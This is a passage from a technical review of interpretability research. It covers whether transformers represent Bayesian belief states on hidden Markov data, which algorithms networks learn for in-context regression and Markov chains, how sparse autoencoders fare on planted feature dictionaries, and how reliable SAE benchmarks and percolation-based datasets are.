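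Shai and colleagues say they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation of beliefs, and finding one in trained networks is an empirical result.

Even a successful belief probe may not reveal anything the network has learned. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on four-state HMMs until their loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the optimum. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with R² between 0.78 and 0.93, but probes on an untrained transformer did about as well, and so did probes given only the last four tokens. This is less of a problem for the Mess3 result, because there the geometry became more accurate during training.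 The results probably differ because Mess3's state persists with probability 0.9 at those settings, so older tokens matter more.

Interventions give better evidence. In the same study, X replaced the activation at one position with the average activation for a chosen hidden state. When tokens identified the states fairly clearly, this reduced the mismatch with that state's true token probabilities from 0.79 to 0.32 in KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Using the average for a wrong state increased the mismatch to 0.94. When tokens carried little information about the states, the effect was no longer specific to the chosen state.

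Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, went back to the original Mess3 network and changed its activations along the directions that probes had found. An ordinary least-squares probe had a decoding error of only 0.0001, but moving the activations along its directions barely affected the output. A probe fitted with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, had a decoding error about 40 times higher, but moving the activations along its directions changed the network's predictions almost exactly as the new belief required. The error in those predictions was about 100 times smaller than with the least-squares probe.

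The explanation is in the formula for a probe's weight on each principal direction of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

Without a penalty, a direction with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while one with covariance 1 and variance 1 gets a weight of 1. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become about 0.1 and 0.99. The unpenalised probe can therefore decode from low-variance directions that the network hardly uses. This happened even though Emneby and colleagues had fitted the probe to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, so a larger sample would not have fixed the problem.

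This is good causal evidence that the network's output depends on a belief-like plane. But Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that made the intervention work best, and they intervened just before the output, where Mess3 beliefs and predictions are nearly interchangeable. The experiment doesn't show how the network updates a belief.

Similar interventions have worked in more complicated settings. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) replaced a transformer's representation of its belief about one of several interacting agents. The transformer's predictions then matched the exact answer for the new belief almost as closely as they had matched the exact answer for the original belief before the change. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that inserting a belief into the language model Qwen3.5-9B as it processed HMM data in its prompt usually moved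 its predictions toward that belief, while inserting a random belief as a control did not.

### How attention constrains the update

The recursive update calculates each belief from the previous one. A transformer with a single attention layer cannot do this, because the belief it forms at one position never reaches the next. It has to compute the belief at each position from the tokens.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention could do instead. It can take each earlier token separately, calculate how that token alone would change the prior belief about the current state, and add up the changes:

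constrained belief = π + Σ_s [ P(current state | token s) − π ]

where π is the prior belief. In Mess3, a token's contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x for every step into the past.

For the two 0s in the earlier example, the latest token adds 0.267 to the probability of state 0, and the one before it adds 0.55 × 0.267 = 0.147. This gives a constrained value of 0.747, close to the exact 0.735. After three 0s, the constrained value is 0.83 and the exact one is 0.79. After a long run of 0s, the constrained value settles at 0.93 and the exact one at 0.82. The constrained value is too high because it adds the same amount for every 0 at a given distance, even though a repeated 0 is less surprising and should change the belief less. With more informative tokens or a more persistent state, it can exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

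Piotrowski and colleagues found this constrained geometry in the activations just after attention, where it formed a different fractal from that of the exact beliefs. The feedforward block that follows, which works on each position separately, then transformed it into approximately the geometry of the exact beliefs. A tool that reported exact Bayesian filtering throughout this network would be wrong about the attention layer, even though the final activations approximately match the exact beliefs.

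The evidence includes the attention weights as well as the shape of the activations. The weights depended mostly on distance and decayed roughly as (1 − 3x)^n, as predicted. The factor 1 − 3x is negative when x is above 1/3, so contributions should alternate in sign. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the theory predicts that one head will not be enough. Networks with one head performed worse, and those with two heads learned the predicted pattern, with one head supplying the positive contributions and the other the negative ones.

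Retraining with a different number of heads is a useful test of the account, but Piotrowski and colleagues did not confirm the account by altering activations in a trained network. An experimenter could change what attention reads from one earlier token and check whether the resulting change in the constrained belief is independent of the other tokens. The match was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 but worse outside that range, and nobody has fully described how the feedforward block corrects the geometry.

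### Two estimators for regression in context

In the Mess3 experiments, the network's output was at least close to optimal for its training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a case where another estimator describes even the output better than the optimal one does. They studied in-context learning, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed.

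Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network received up to 16 pairs of an input x and a target y = w · x + noise, and predicted the target for each input from the pairs before it. The experimenters drew a fixed collection of M lists from a Gaussian distribution and took every training task from that collection. Two estimators were known beforehand.

The optimal one for the training data assumes that w is in the collection. It averages the M lists, weighting each by how well it fits the examples:

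ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i ∝ exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ² )

where σ² is the noise variance. The other is ridge regression, which is optimal if w could be any list drawn from the Gaussian:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the example inputs and y lists their targets.

The discrete estimator and ridge regression disagree most on new tasks. Suppose w is a single number, the collection contains only −1 and +1, and σ² = 0.25. Given one example with x = 1 and y = 0.2, the discrete estimator gives 0.66 and ridge regression gives 0.16. After four identical examples, the estimates are 0.997 and 0.19. With more data, the discrete estimate moves closer to +1, which is wrong because the true w isn't in the collection.

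With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the discrete estimator and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the discrete estimator until the number of tasks reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, the extra sequences moved the network toward ridge regression, and so away from the optimum for its own training data.

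To test whether the network had simply stored the tasks imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the discrete estimator with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to give the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this estimator. Training smaller networks for four times as long didn't remove the transition. However, penalising large weights lowered the threshold at which it occurs, and making a small network wider or deeper raised it.

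This behaviour is non-Bayesian, as the title calls it, only relative to the training collection. Ridge regression is Bayes-optimal for the Gaussian distribution that produced the collection. Anyone who uses the Bayes optimum as ground truth therefore has to decide which prior the network has effectively learned.

The evidence here comes from the network's predictions, not its activations, and no intervention tested how the network computes those predictions. A network could reach the ridge estimate by solving the equations directly or by something like gradient descent.

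### Four algorithms for mixtures of Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared a two-layer transformer with four algorithms throughout training. They drew between 4 and 2,048 random Markov chains, in which the next token depends only on the current one. They generated each training sequence from one of these chains and trained the transformer to predict the next token.

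Two of the algorithms retrieve training chains. Each averages the chains' transition probabilities:

P(next = j) = Σ_n q_n T_n(i, j)

Here i is the current token, T_n is chain n's transition matrix, and q_n is the weight the algorithm gives to that chain. Bigram retrieval sets q_n from the probability of the observed transitions, which is the optimal rule for the training data. Unigram retrieval sets it from the token frequencies and ignores their order. The other two algorithms use only the current sequence. Unigram inference predicts each token according to how often it has appeared. Bigram inference counts transitions:

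P(next = j) = (1 + number of i-to-j transitions) / (k + number of transitions from i)

where k is the number of possible tokens.

A small example shows how much the algorithms can differ. It has two tokens, A and B, and two equally common training chains. One chain switches tokens with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The sequence so far is ABABABA.

| Algorithm | Probability that B comes next |
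|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.43 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.50 |
| Bigram inference | 0.80 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.90 |

Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the algorithms apart. The first shuffles the input, which changes a bigram algorithm's predictions much more than a unigram algorithm's. The second gives the network sequences from an unfamiliar chain. This separates retrieval from inference, because a retrieving network's predictions are closer to its training chains than to a new random set of chains.

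Each of the four algorithms best described the network under some conditions. The network tended to retrieve when trained on few chains and to infer when trained on many. With 64 chains, the same network began with unigram inference, changed to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 training steps slowly moved to bigram retrieval. Its performance on unfamiliar chains then got worse as it approached the optimum for its training chains.

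A weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions matched the network's predictions almost perfectly throughout. The weights, fitted only on familiar chains, also predicted how the network's performance on unfamiliar chains would change. The behavioural match is impressive, but it doesn't show that the network computes four predictions and averages them.

Park and colleagues describe their internal evidence as preliminary. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from the network's neurons during bigram retrieval but not during bigram inference, as one would expect from the two algorithms. An experimenter could test this account by altering one stored matrix and checking whether predictions change only for sequences for which its chain has a large weight.

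The phases also depend on the network's width and how tokens are encoded. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before bigram inference appeared. When each token also encoded the latest transition, unigram retrieval disappeared, presumably because transitions had become easy to count. An answer key based on the data alone would not account for these changes.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

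In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" if they have an exact posterior and far too many possible cases for a network to memorise. In one task, a random one-to-one mapping pairs 20 input symbols with 20 output symbols. The network receives some of the pairs and predicts the output for a new input. The correct prediction gives equal probability to every unused output. If four remain, for example, the entropy (uncertainty) of the prediction should be 2 bits.

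A small transformer's entropy was within 0.003 bits of the exact value on average. In a second task, each sequence came from a new HMM whose probabilities were encoded at the start of the input. The average error was 0.000075 bits at the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long. Since different distributions can have the same entropy, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full distributions and found close agreement.

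A program can compute the exact posterior in the mapping task by crossing used outputs off a list, without representing any of the roughly 2.4 × 10^18 possible mappings. The task is therefore weaker evidence for Bayesian elimination than the number of mappings suggests. Agarwal and colleagues found that an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, did almost as well on this task but much worse on HMMs. The HMM result is harder to explain with a shortcut, and the low error on longer sequences suggests that the network learned a method it can keep applying.

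They inferred a three-stage process from the geometry of the activations. The first layer sets up a separate direction for each input symbol, the middle layers narrow attention to the possibilities that remain, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. They also removed parts of the mapping network. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer was especially important. This shows that the network depends on those parts, but removing a layer would damage many other algorithms too. Replacing one partial list of used outputs with another would be a more specific test, because the predictions should change to match the new list.

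The paper's phrase "exact Bayesian inference" refers to the network's outputs, not to uncertainty about its weights. Two later commentaries interpret it this way. *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) describes the result as computation by a trained network with fixed weights, and distinguishes it from the mathematics of training. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical reply, accepts that small transformers can approximate posterior predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes gradient training Bayesian updating over weights.

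*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), a follow-up by two of the original researchers, shows how easily a network can learn only part of the optimal method. It used mappings of 16 symbols. Half were arbitrary one-to-one mappings and half were rotations, which add the same number to every input and wrap round at 16. After three input-output pairs consistent with a rotation, the posterior probability of that rotation is 0.995, so the optimal prediction puts nearly all its probability on one output. A network that only rules out used outputs would still spread its prediction over the 13 that remain.

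With ordinary number tokens, the transformer came close to the optimum. When the experimenters relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and gave the new order in a header, it learned to cross off outputs but not to recognise rotations. A network more than 100 times larger, with 316 million parameters, did hardly any better. Bayes' rule gives equivalent answers whatever the labels, so these networks had not learned a general version of it.

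In this case, an intervention supports the explanation. Giving a trained network the wrong header, or none, left its error unchanged, so the network was not using the header for this task. Other networks could learn to decode the header perfectly when that was their only task, but largely failed to combine decoding with addition. Random relabelling did no harm when applying a special mapping twice returned the starting symbol, because a network can recognise that pattern without arithmetic. Dalal and colleagues conclude that success depends on whether the network can extract the relevant evidence from its tokens.

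### Graph networks on the stochastic block model

The stochastic block model plants groups in a random graph. With n nodes in k equal groups, it connects two nodes with probability a/n if they share a group and b/n if they do not. The task is to recover the groups from the connections, and its difficulty depends on

SNR = (a − b)² / ( k (a + (k − 1)b) )

For two groups, a = 8 and b = 2 give an SNR of 1.8, while a = 6 and b = 4 give 0.2, although the average node has five neighbours in both cases. *Supervised Community Detection with Line Graph Neural Networks* (2017) explains that with two groups, recovery becomes possible and BP starts to work at SNR = 1. With more than four groups, there is a hard phase at a somewhat lower SNR. According to *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016), above the two-group threshold BP labels as many nodes correctly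 as any method can. Below it, the graph gives almost no information about whether a typical pair of nodes shares a group.

Spectral methods, which use an eigenvector of a matrix built from the graph, can reach the same threshold as BP with a suitable matrix. This works because BP starts near a state where every node is equally likely to be in either group, and its update is almost linear there. Repeating a linear update amounts to power iteration, the standard way to find a leading eigenvector. A network that starts to succeed at SNR = 1 could therefore be using either method. The same ambiguity arises in the spiked matrix model, where PCA and AMP share a threshold.

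Graph neural networks could plausibly learn both. Such a network gives each node a vector of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the node's neighbours. *On Graph Neural Networks versus Graph-Augmented MLPs* (2020) describes one such network as a learnable generalisation of power iteration and tests it on two-group graphs at five values of the SNR. Unlike simpler models, the graph network did not need the experimenter to supply suitable matrices. These tests give evidence about what the network can learn, but they don't show how it finds the groups.

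Some of a graph network's ability to detect groups may not come from training. *Mean-field theory of graph neural networks in graph partitioning* (2018) calculates the limit at which even an untrained network stops detecting them. An untrained network is therefore an essential control, as it is for the HMM probes.

Neither of these graph-network studies establishes a mechanism from activations, but an intervention could distinguish BP from power iteration on the graph's plain connection matrix. In plain power iteration, a change at one node returns to it from its neighbours two rounds later. BP prevents this because each message leaves out what the receiver sent. An experimenter could also test the network without examining its activations, by adding a few nodes with very many neighbours. Eigenvectors of the plain matrix tend to concentrate on such nodes, while BP is much less sensitive to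 them.

### What the optimal algorithm can predict

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the exact Bayesian prediction minimises the average training loss, so an ideal network with unlimited data and capacity would output that prediction. This is a sensible first guess about a real network's output, but the regression experiments show that it can fail when the training tasks are very diverse. It is a weaker guess about how a real network computes its output, because the one-layer Mess3 network cannot pass a belief from one position to the next.

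The optimum is more useful as a starting point for deriving candidates. Piotrowski and colleagues got precise predictions by identifying the parts of the exact update that attention could carry out. For other tasks, the candidates should include optimal inference under a different prior and optimal inference without evidence the network may be unable to extract, such as the header. Experimenters should compare the candidates at several points in training, since the best description can change while the data stay the same.

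Even after the evidence favours Bayesian inference, a network may represent the beliefs in more than one way. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) works through an example with two independent hidden variables, each with two possible values. A network could represent the joint belief over all four combinations, which takes three numbers, or a separate belief about each variable, which takes two. The paper concludes that transformers learn the separate beliefs. Linear probes for the separate beliefs would succeed on both representations, so they cannot distinguish between them. A linear probe for the joint probabilities would succeed only on the joint representation, because the joint probabilities are products of the separate beliefs and therefore not linear in them.

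## Tests of feature-finding tools on planted features

The experiments so far all started from a trained network. An experimenter can also test a feature-finding tool, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), without one. The experimenter adds together known directions to make artificial activations, then checks whether the tool finds those directions. The experimenter therefore knows the correct answer without having to work out what a network learned. If the tool misses the directions, the cause is the tool, its training, or the way the experimenter set up the task.

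An experimenter can also plant hidden variables in data, train a network on the data, and apply the tool to the network's activations. This is closer to how people use these tools, but a failure is harder to interpret because the network may never have represented the variable that the tool didn't find.

### Planted dictionaries

Suppose the activations have n dimensions. The experimenter draws m random directions of length 1, the features, and makes them the columns of a matrix Φ, the dictionary. Each artificial activation is

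y = Φx

where x is a list of m non-negative coefficients, most of them zero. If m is larger than n, the features cannot all be at right angles, and their overlap (superposition) makes them harder to separate. Finding Φ from many examples of y is an old problem known as dictionary learning.

An SAE computes a code c = ReLU(Wy + b) and rebuilds the activation as Ψc. The columns of Ψ are its atoms, which should match the features. The standard version minimises the average of

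½ ‖y − Ψc‖² + λ Σ c_i

where λ now stands for the strength of the penalty that keeps the code sparse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, score the match by pairing atoms with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the largest total similarity. With L atoms w_j and m features v_i, the score is

MCC = (1 / min(L, m)) Σ |w_j · v_i|

where the sum runs over the matched pairs. If three pairs have similarities of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.55, the score is 0.71, although the SAE has found only one feature. It therefore helps to count good matches as well. Chance also matters. In 64 dimensions, the nearest of 256 random atoms typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with a given feature.

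### A phase diagram with neither expected phase

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) invites mathematicians to work on the open problems in Lionel Levine's public repository. Problem MAIS-O43 specifies an experiment on features that occur only when another feature does, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". An SAE may learn one atom for such a combination instead of one for each part. The goal is to find where the SAE stops recovering the dictionary and starts merging features as the fraction of nested pairs, the penalty λ and the number of atoms vary.

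Plascencia (2026) made the first measurements in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The planted dictionary had 256 random features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs. Each feature was active with probability 1/32, except that in nested pairs the child could be active only if its parent was. Active features had strengths between 1 and 2. Plascencia trained the SAEs on 262,144 noiseless activations. A fit counted as a recovery if every feature had its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. An atom counted as a merge if it nearly equalled a weighted sum of two features without being close to either.

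Plascencia ran 200 fits under the exact protocol, covering ten of the 165 combinations of settings with 20 random starts each. No fit recovered the dictionary or contained a merged atom. Only 0.42 percent of the features had their own atom at the 0.95 level. The table gives averages for the six combinations in which half the pairs were nested.

| Atoms | Penalty λ | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 (of 256) | Atoms active at once |
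|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.47 | 2 | 31% |
| 256 | 0.0003 | 0.51 | 10 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.57 | 15 | 30% |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.73 | 23 | 45% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0 | 48% |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 34 | 23% |

The median cosines are well above chance, so training moved the atoms toward the features, but the atoms still ended far from them. The reconstruction was nevertheless nearly perfect, with a squared error of at most about a thousandth of the activations' average squared length.

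The last column helps to explain how both can be true. In the fourth row, about 115 atoms were active at once, although only about six features were. In a 64-dimensional space, 115 directions can produce the same activation in many different ways, so an SAE can reconstruct it well with the wrong directions. (Plascencia counted any activation above 10⁻⁸, so some of these atoms may contribute almost nothing.)

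Insufficient training could also produce poor matches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes toy models in which rare features got so few gradient updates that an under-trained model looked as if it had put its features in superposition. Plascencia checked for this by doubling the number of updates in the best-aligned setting with 256 atoms, and the median cosine moved only from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training reached 0.739 in about a sixty-fourth of the time. That made it easy to run all 165 combinations, another 3,300 fits, which again produced no recoveries or merges. A third of these fits had only 128 atoms and so could not have recovered 256 features, but the others could have.

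Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. It is well established for this dictionary and this type of SAE, though 20 runs without a success are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 14 percent in any one setting. The experiment is less informative about nesting. Nesting made little difference, but it also makes a feature much rarer, active once in 1,024 activations instead of once in 32, so the effects of nesting and rarity could be offsetting each other.

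### The optimum and what training reaches

The lack of merging is surprising because Levine's agenda includes a proof that merging is optimal for a single nested pair. Suppose the two features are at right angles, and the parent is sometimes active alone and sometimes with the child, always with strength 1. If the atoms match the true features, the code for both together is (1, 1), with a penalty of 2λ. A single atom along the combined direction can reconstruct the same activation with a coefficient of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. When the parent is active alone, the penalty is λ in either case. The dictionary without the child therefore has the lower loss.

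Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a more general rule that no atom in an optimal dictionary is active only when another atom is. A true child feature breaks this rule, so an SAE that optimised its objective perfectly would still miss it. Dorrell also found that SAEs trained on real activations satisfy such conditions on their own training data and increasingly violate them on less similar data. This suggests that some SAEs get near an optimum, although a dictionary can meet these conditions without being the best one.

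Plascencia's SAEs found neither the true dictionary nor the merged one, but training may still have reached the lowest loss. The proof about merging covers two features and assumes the best possible code for each activation, whereas an SAE has to produce its code in one step with a simple encoder. The optimum for such an encoder with 256 features is unknown. Plascencia also lists the limited sample and the path of training as possible reasons the SAEs found neither dictionary.

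Existing recovery theorems do not apply directly here, because their assumptions differ from Plascencia's setup. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse SAEs with no bias and no sparsity penalty. In one example, three features share two dimensions, with one along the first axis and the other two pointing in opposite directions along the second. If the features' coefficients are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite features mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The optimal SAE has the right directions but returns coefficients of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 instead of the true ones.

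The same paper proves that the optimum recovers everything in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time, provided that no two features point partly the same way. Plascencia's data violate both conditions. An average of eight features are active at once when none are nested, and the dictionary is random, so about half of all pairs point partly the same way.

A theorem about training would be more useful here than one about the optimum. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves one for a different training method, which adjusts each unit's bias to keep the unit active on only a few inputs. Under the theorem, this method recovers every feature when the data come from the paper's model of sparse mixtures and meet certain conditions. Running it on Plascencia's data would be an obvious next test.

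Knowing the dictionary makes the problem much easier. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study a single ReLU layer that uses the true dictionary. They prove that, for m well-spread features in n dimensions, the layer can usually identify the active features as long as the expected number of them is at most of order n / log m. For 256 features in 64 dimensions, n / log m is about 12, though the theorem leaves the constant open. A simple encoder might therefore be good enough for data like Plascencia's, which would make finding the dictionary the hard part. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also treats reading features through a known encoder and identifying an unknown encoder as separate problems.

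### Different SAEs on the same features

When a tool fails on planted features, the features may be impossible to recover from the data. A second tool that succeeds on the same data rules this out. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) provide such a case in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once, and gave four types of SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity.

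When all features were equally common, three of the SAE types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found three of 3,200, even with a lenient threshold of cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, recovered 99.9 percent of the features. The data therefore contained enough information for an SAE with a simple encoder to recover them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's hard limit, which reduces the number of other decompositions that training can find.

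Real features probably vary a great deal in how often they occur. When the planted features also varied in this way, TopK recovered 43 percent of them and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four types still explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK had the advantage of being given the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network.

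SynthSAEBench is a larger test with more of the structure that people expect in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The most common features are active several hundred times as often as the rarest. 128 trees contain 10,880 of the features, and within a tree a child can be active only when its parent is, and never at the same time as a sibling. Activity is also weakly correlated across features.

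They recommend SAEs with only 4,096 atoms, arguing that SAEs for language models always have fewer atoms than the model has features. An SAE of this size cannot find the whole dictionary, but it could score a perfect MCC by matching 4,096 of the features.

The best type of sparse autoencoder (SAE), Matryoshka, detected when features were active with an F1 score of about 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Ordinary probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so missing information does not explain most of the SAE's shortfall from a perfect score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum standard because every feature in it really is a linear direction, as SAEs assume, so a type of SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. They agree with the objection that the narrow dictionary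 itself rewards an SAE for blending features, but consider this part of the problem to solve, since real SAEs face it too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's most useful finding concerns matching-pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly pick the atom that best fits what remains of the activation and subtract its contribution. These SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the types tested but did poorly at finding features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the same features to overlap more. As the dimensions decreased, reconstruction got worse for the other types but improved for matching-pursuit SAEs, while the latter's MCC and F1 scores fell. The matching-pursuit SAEs were evidently using accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations. On a language model, where only reconstruction can be measured, they would have appeared to improve.

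Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders overfit easily, which might explain why simple ones are hard to beat. But a more elaborate encoder can help, depending on how it handles overlap. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) introduces BeFOND, an SAE whose units can suppress one another when they explain the same evidence. On SynthSAEBench data, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap tested, and removing the interactions between units reduced its MCC as overlap increased.

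### Checking benchmarks against a perfect answer

Nobody can calculate an MCC for a real language model, so researchers rely on indirect benchmarks, such as how well a few atoms predict a known concept or how well a language model can describe when an atom is active. Korznikov and colleagues tested four such measures by comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. One baseline froze the decoder at its random starting values, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let each decoder direction change only while its cosine with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or more.

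On activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the baselines did nearly as well as fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for predicting concepts, 0.73 compared with 0.72 for causal editing, and 0.79 compared with 0.85 for reconstruction. Good scores on these measures are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned the right features.

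A soft-frozen SAE could still have learned a good deal about the features, so the fully frozen versions are stricter controls. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the nearest of its SAE's 73,728 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.09 with any given feature. Soft freezing lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine of 0.8), which could raise its cosine with the feature to about 0.67. That is roughly as close as Plascencia's trained atoms came.

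Planted features allow a more direct check, because an experimenter can score a perfect answer on the benchmark. Chanin (2026, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*) trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and adapted three measures from SAEBench, the standard suite, to SynthSAEBench's features. Chanin also built an oracle whose decoder is the 4,096 most common true features and whose encoder returns their exact coefficients. A sound measure of feature recovery should not rank any trained SAE above this oracle.

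Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on examples where two attributes always occur together. It then removes the atoms most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. At the usual setting, which removes ten atoms, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above the oracle. With 500 atoms removed, the rank correlation between SCR and MCC was −0.64, so SAEs that were better by MCC tended to score worse on SCR.

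Another measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether removing the atoms for one category leaves probes for related categories intact. At the usual setting, its correlation with MCC was −0.03. For SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, scores on both measures also got worse during training when 500 atoms were removed, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a few atoms, performed best. Its correlation with MCC was mostly between 0.5 and 0.9 for features within the SAE's range. But at the usual setting, nearly every SAE had a probing score above 0.99 on single features, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore identify a bad SAE but is less reliable for ranking decent ones.

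Chanin could not test automated interpretation or causal editing this way, because both methods need real text or a real language model and the planted features have no meaning in words. The comparisons with frozen baselines included both measures, and the partly random SAEs did about as well on them as the trained ones.

### Percolation clusters as planted data

Brill and Carlson, whose dataset belongs to the PIRAMID programme, plant hidden variables in data and train networks on the result. Their data come from percolation theory, which studies the clusters that neighbouring sites form when a lattice is filled at random. Above a critical density, an infinite cluster appears. In a lattice with many dimensions, clusters almost never contain loops, and exact theory is available. At the critical density, the number of clusters of size s falls off as s^(−5/2), and each cluster is a fractal of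 dimension 4, so the experimenter does not need to tune how unequal the cluster sizes are or how the points spread out. Simulating such a lattice directly would be infeasible, but Brill and Carlson use an equivalent method that grows random trees and requires computation almost in proportion to the number of points.

The hidden variables record how a cluster comes together. Suppose a cluster has four points, a, b, c and d, in a chain. Each point starts with its own hidden value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The connections then switch on in random order. If a joins b first, the pair gets a new hidden value. If c then joins d, that pair gets one too, and when the pairs join, all four points get a shared value. The target that the network has to predict for a is

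y_a = (z_a + z_ab + z_abcd) / √3

The result is a hierarchy of categories, like animal, dog and poodle, each with a numerical value. It differs from the trees in the sequence experiments, where a parent symbol produces the parts of a sequence.

Brill and Carlson trained networks with three blocks to predict a point's target from its position. They used two datasets: a single cluster of 200,000 points, and a dataset of many clusters that started with two million points. The table shows the fraction of variance that each method explained.

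| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Trained network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Brill and Carlson use nearest neighbour, which copies the target of the closest known point, to estimate the best performance achievable in practice. The network beat this estimate on the dataset with many clusters, so it is not an upper bound. An experimenter could calculate a true upper bound from the tree. Given the tree, the targets follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and belief propagation gives the best prediction for each unseen point. The network has to infer the tree from positions, so it might perform well below this bound, but it could not exceed it on average.

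Linear probes recovered the hidden values more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw input. The advantage was largest for values shared by relatively few points. The broadest categories are already fairly easy to recover from a point's position, so a successful probe for one of them is weaker evidence that the network computed anything.

The probes did about equally well at every block, whereas in the transformers trained on tree-structured sequences, higher ancestors became readable in later layers. Brill and Carlson see no sign that their network builds up the hierarchical sum step by step, and probes for the partial sums showed no progression either. These results therefore do not support the idea that the network follows the process that generated the data, with each block handling one level of the hierarchy. It is unknown what the network does instead, and Brill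 and Carlson call their probes correlational.

### A prediction tested by retraining

In a second percolation study, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues made a claim about learning and tested it experimentally. They filled each site of 16 × 16 square lattices with probability h and kept only lattices in which filled sites connected the bottom to the top. A transformer with 15 million parameters learned to predict the sites one at a time, from the bottom row upward, on lattices with h between 0.35 and 0.6.

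A magnet's susceptibility is how much its magnetisation responds to a small change in an outside field. Here the outside quantity is h. Hitchcock and colleagues sample many sets of weights close to the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and estimate how the average loss over these samples would change if h changed slightly.

For the full loss, the result mainly reflected how well the network had adapted to different values of h. Hitchcock and colleagues therefore isolated the contribution of critical sites, which must be filled for the lattice to connect, given the sites already shown. This contribution was positive throughout and larger at small h. They interpreted this to mean that sparser lattices make it easier to learn about connection. That is plausible, because when few sites are filled, more of them have to be part of the connecting path.

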